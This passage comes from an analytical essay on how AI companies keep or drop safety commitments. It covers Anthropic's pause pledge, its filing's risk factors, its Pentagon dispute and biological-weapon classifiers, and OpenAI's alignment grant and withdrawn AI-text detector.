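Several of the risk factors in Anthropic's filing concern its safety positions. One is its governance, because a board that balances shareholders' interests against humanity's may not maximise profit. Another is the 30-day retention rule, which Mowshowitz says the filing discusses. He partly blames the rule for a weak third quarter. Anthropic also admits that its success depends on having the best models and that this could conflict with safety, since its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reports that the company will let evaluators work inside its offices whether or not other companies do, but will slow the most advanced development only if the rest of the industry does too. It had taken a similar position in its scaling policy eight months earlier.

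Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is another reason to doubt that insurers will demand safeguards against one.

None of this proves that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, since its lawyers had a reason to include extinction whatever its executives believed. But The State of AI argues that although Anthropic could talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, as a way to stand out from its rivals, the same talk in a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to invest. The site also mentions Coxon, a former employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. The reputation attracts staff as well as customers,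 so a safeguard that no customer wants may still help a company hire.

### Safetywashing, and a refusal that cost money

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the harshest accusation in its title. It points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it promised to pause, and describes the promise as the only line in the policy that could have stopped a release. The company got credit for the promise for more than two years. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes TIME as observing that Anthropic's leaders had cited the promise as evidence that they would resist market incentives to rush.

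Whether this was safetywashing depends partly on what Anthropic intended in 2023, which the public documents don't settle. Anthropic wrote down its exceptions and announced the 2026 change openly. But Williams and Freund say it gave people the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. This is a fair criticism even if everyone involved was sincere. A customer or employee who chose Anthropic because of the promise had less protection than they thought.

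The accusation that Anthropic keeps only promises that are easy to keep is harder to reconcile with its dispute with the Pentagon. The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

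The government, a customer, wanted Anthropic to drop a safety position, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts ruled, and that other customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may have impressed some staff and consumers, but a company interested only in sales would probably have compromised with the government.

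This counterexample is limited because only part of it concerns catastrophic risk as the term is usually defined in this field. Mass surveillance gravely harms liberty but does not cause mass casualties. Fully autonomous weapons are closer to the usual definition because they remove people from decisions to kill.

Anthropic refused the government two uses of its models and dropped its pause commitment in the same month. The difference in what the company stood to lose may explain a lot. The refusal put one large customer and some related business at risk, while a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. The refusal was also simpler, because deciding when to pause would have required judging dangers that Anthropic's own tests could neither confirm nor rule out.

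### Other exceptions

OpenAI has continued to pay for some alignment research that it can't sell. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the fund set up by Britain's AI Security Institute, to help independent researchers pursue ideas outside the large companies. The grant is welcome, but small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI noted that outsiders often find it difficult to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, which is the kind of research the Superalignment team had expected to do.

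Work on safeguards can also grow after a company's catastrophic-risk policy stops mentioning the risk they address. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had previously kept under assessment. A few months later, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5. A reader who compared only the policy texts would have thought cybersecurity was becoming less important to the company.

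Companies sometimes withdraw safeguards that customers want. In January 2023 OpenAI released a free tool for recognising text written by AI. Teachers badly wanted such a tool, and it might also have helped to expose disinformation. In OpenAI's tests it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it in July because it wasn't accurate enough. Other companies went on selling similar detectors, so a lack of demand was probably not the reason.

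### Could the pitch have made the difference?

These safeguards may have failed for reasons other than not being presented as product fixes. They differed from the saleable ones in many other ways, above all in cost. The latest design for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers adds around 1% to computing costs, whereas a pause stops the company from selling its next model, so no wording would make the two equally attractive.

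Suppose, with invented figures, that companies keep 90% of cheap safeguards and 20% of expensive ones, regardless of the arguments for them. Advocates find a business case for ten safeguards, eight of them cheap, and argue for ten others, two of them cheap, only as protection against catastrophe. On average, companies keep 7.6 of the first ten (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) and 3.4 of the second ten (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2). The business case appears to more than double a safeguard's chances of being kept, but in this example the difference comes entirely from cost.

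The cases in the public record are also a poor sample. Journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one, and a researcher who never got any compute may have nothing to tell them. The reasons companies publish don't help much either. Anthropic's explanation combines competition, politics, cost and uncertain science, and each would have made a pause less attractive whether or not the pause had a business case.

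Competition is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's policy change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Executives have reasons to prefer that explanation to one about revenue, but the policy text supports his account, since its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The Pentagon's threats are a weaker explanation, even though an Enterprise AI World headline mentioned them alongside the policy change. Painter had already reviewed an early draft, and Anthropic published its first risk report with the policy, so it had probably been preparing the change for some time. A change in scientific judgement explains OpenAI's decision on persuasion better than it explains why the Superalignment team didn't receive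 its compute, because nobody at OpenAI announced that controlling superintelligence had become easier.

Anthropic's defences against chemical and biological weapons are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they were in use before they had a business case. Anthropic deployed them in May 2025, about a year before they made it possible to sell Fable 5. The early classifiers were expensive to run, and customers had not asked for them. Anthropic credits its scaling policy with getting the work done, because the policy made these protections a condition of releasing more capable models. A public rule with a consequence attached thus gave Anthropic the kind of incentive that a sales argument is supposed to provide. But Anthropic could meet the rule at what it called a reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show whether it would have kept to the rule if the classifiers had stayed expensive.
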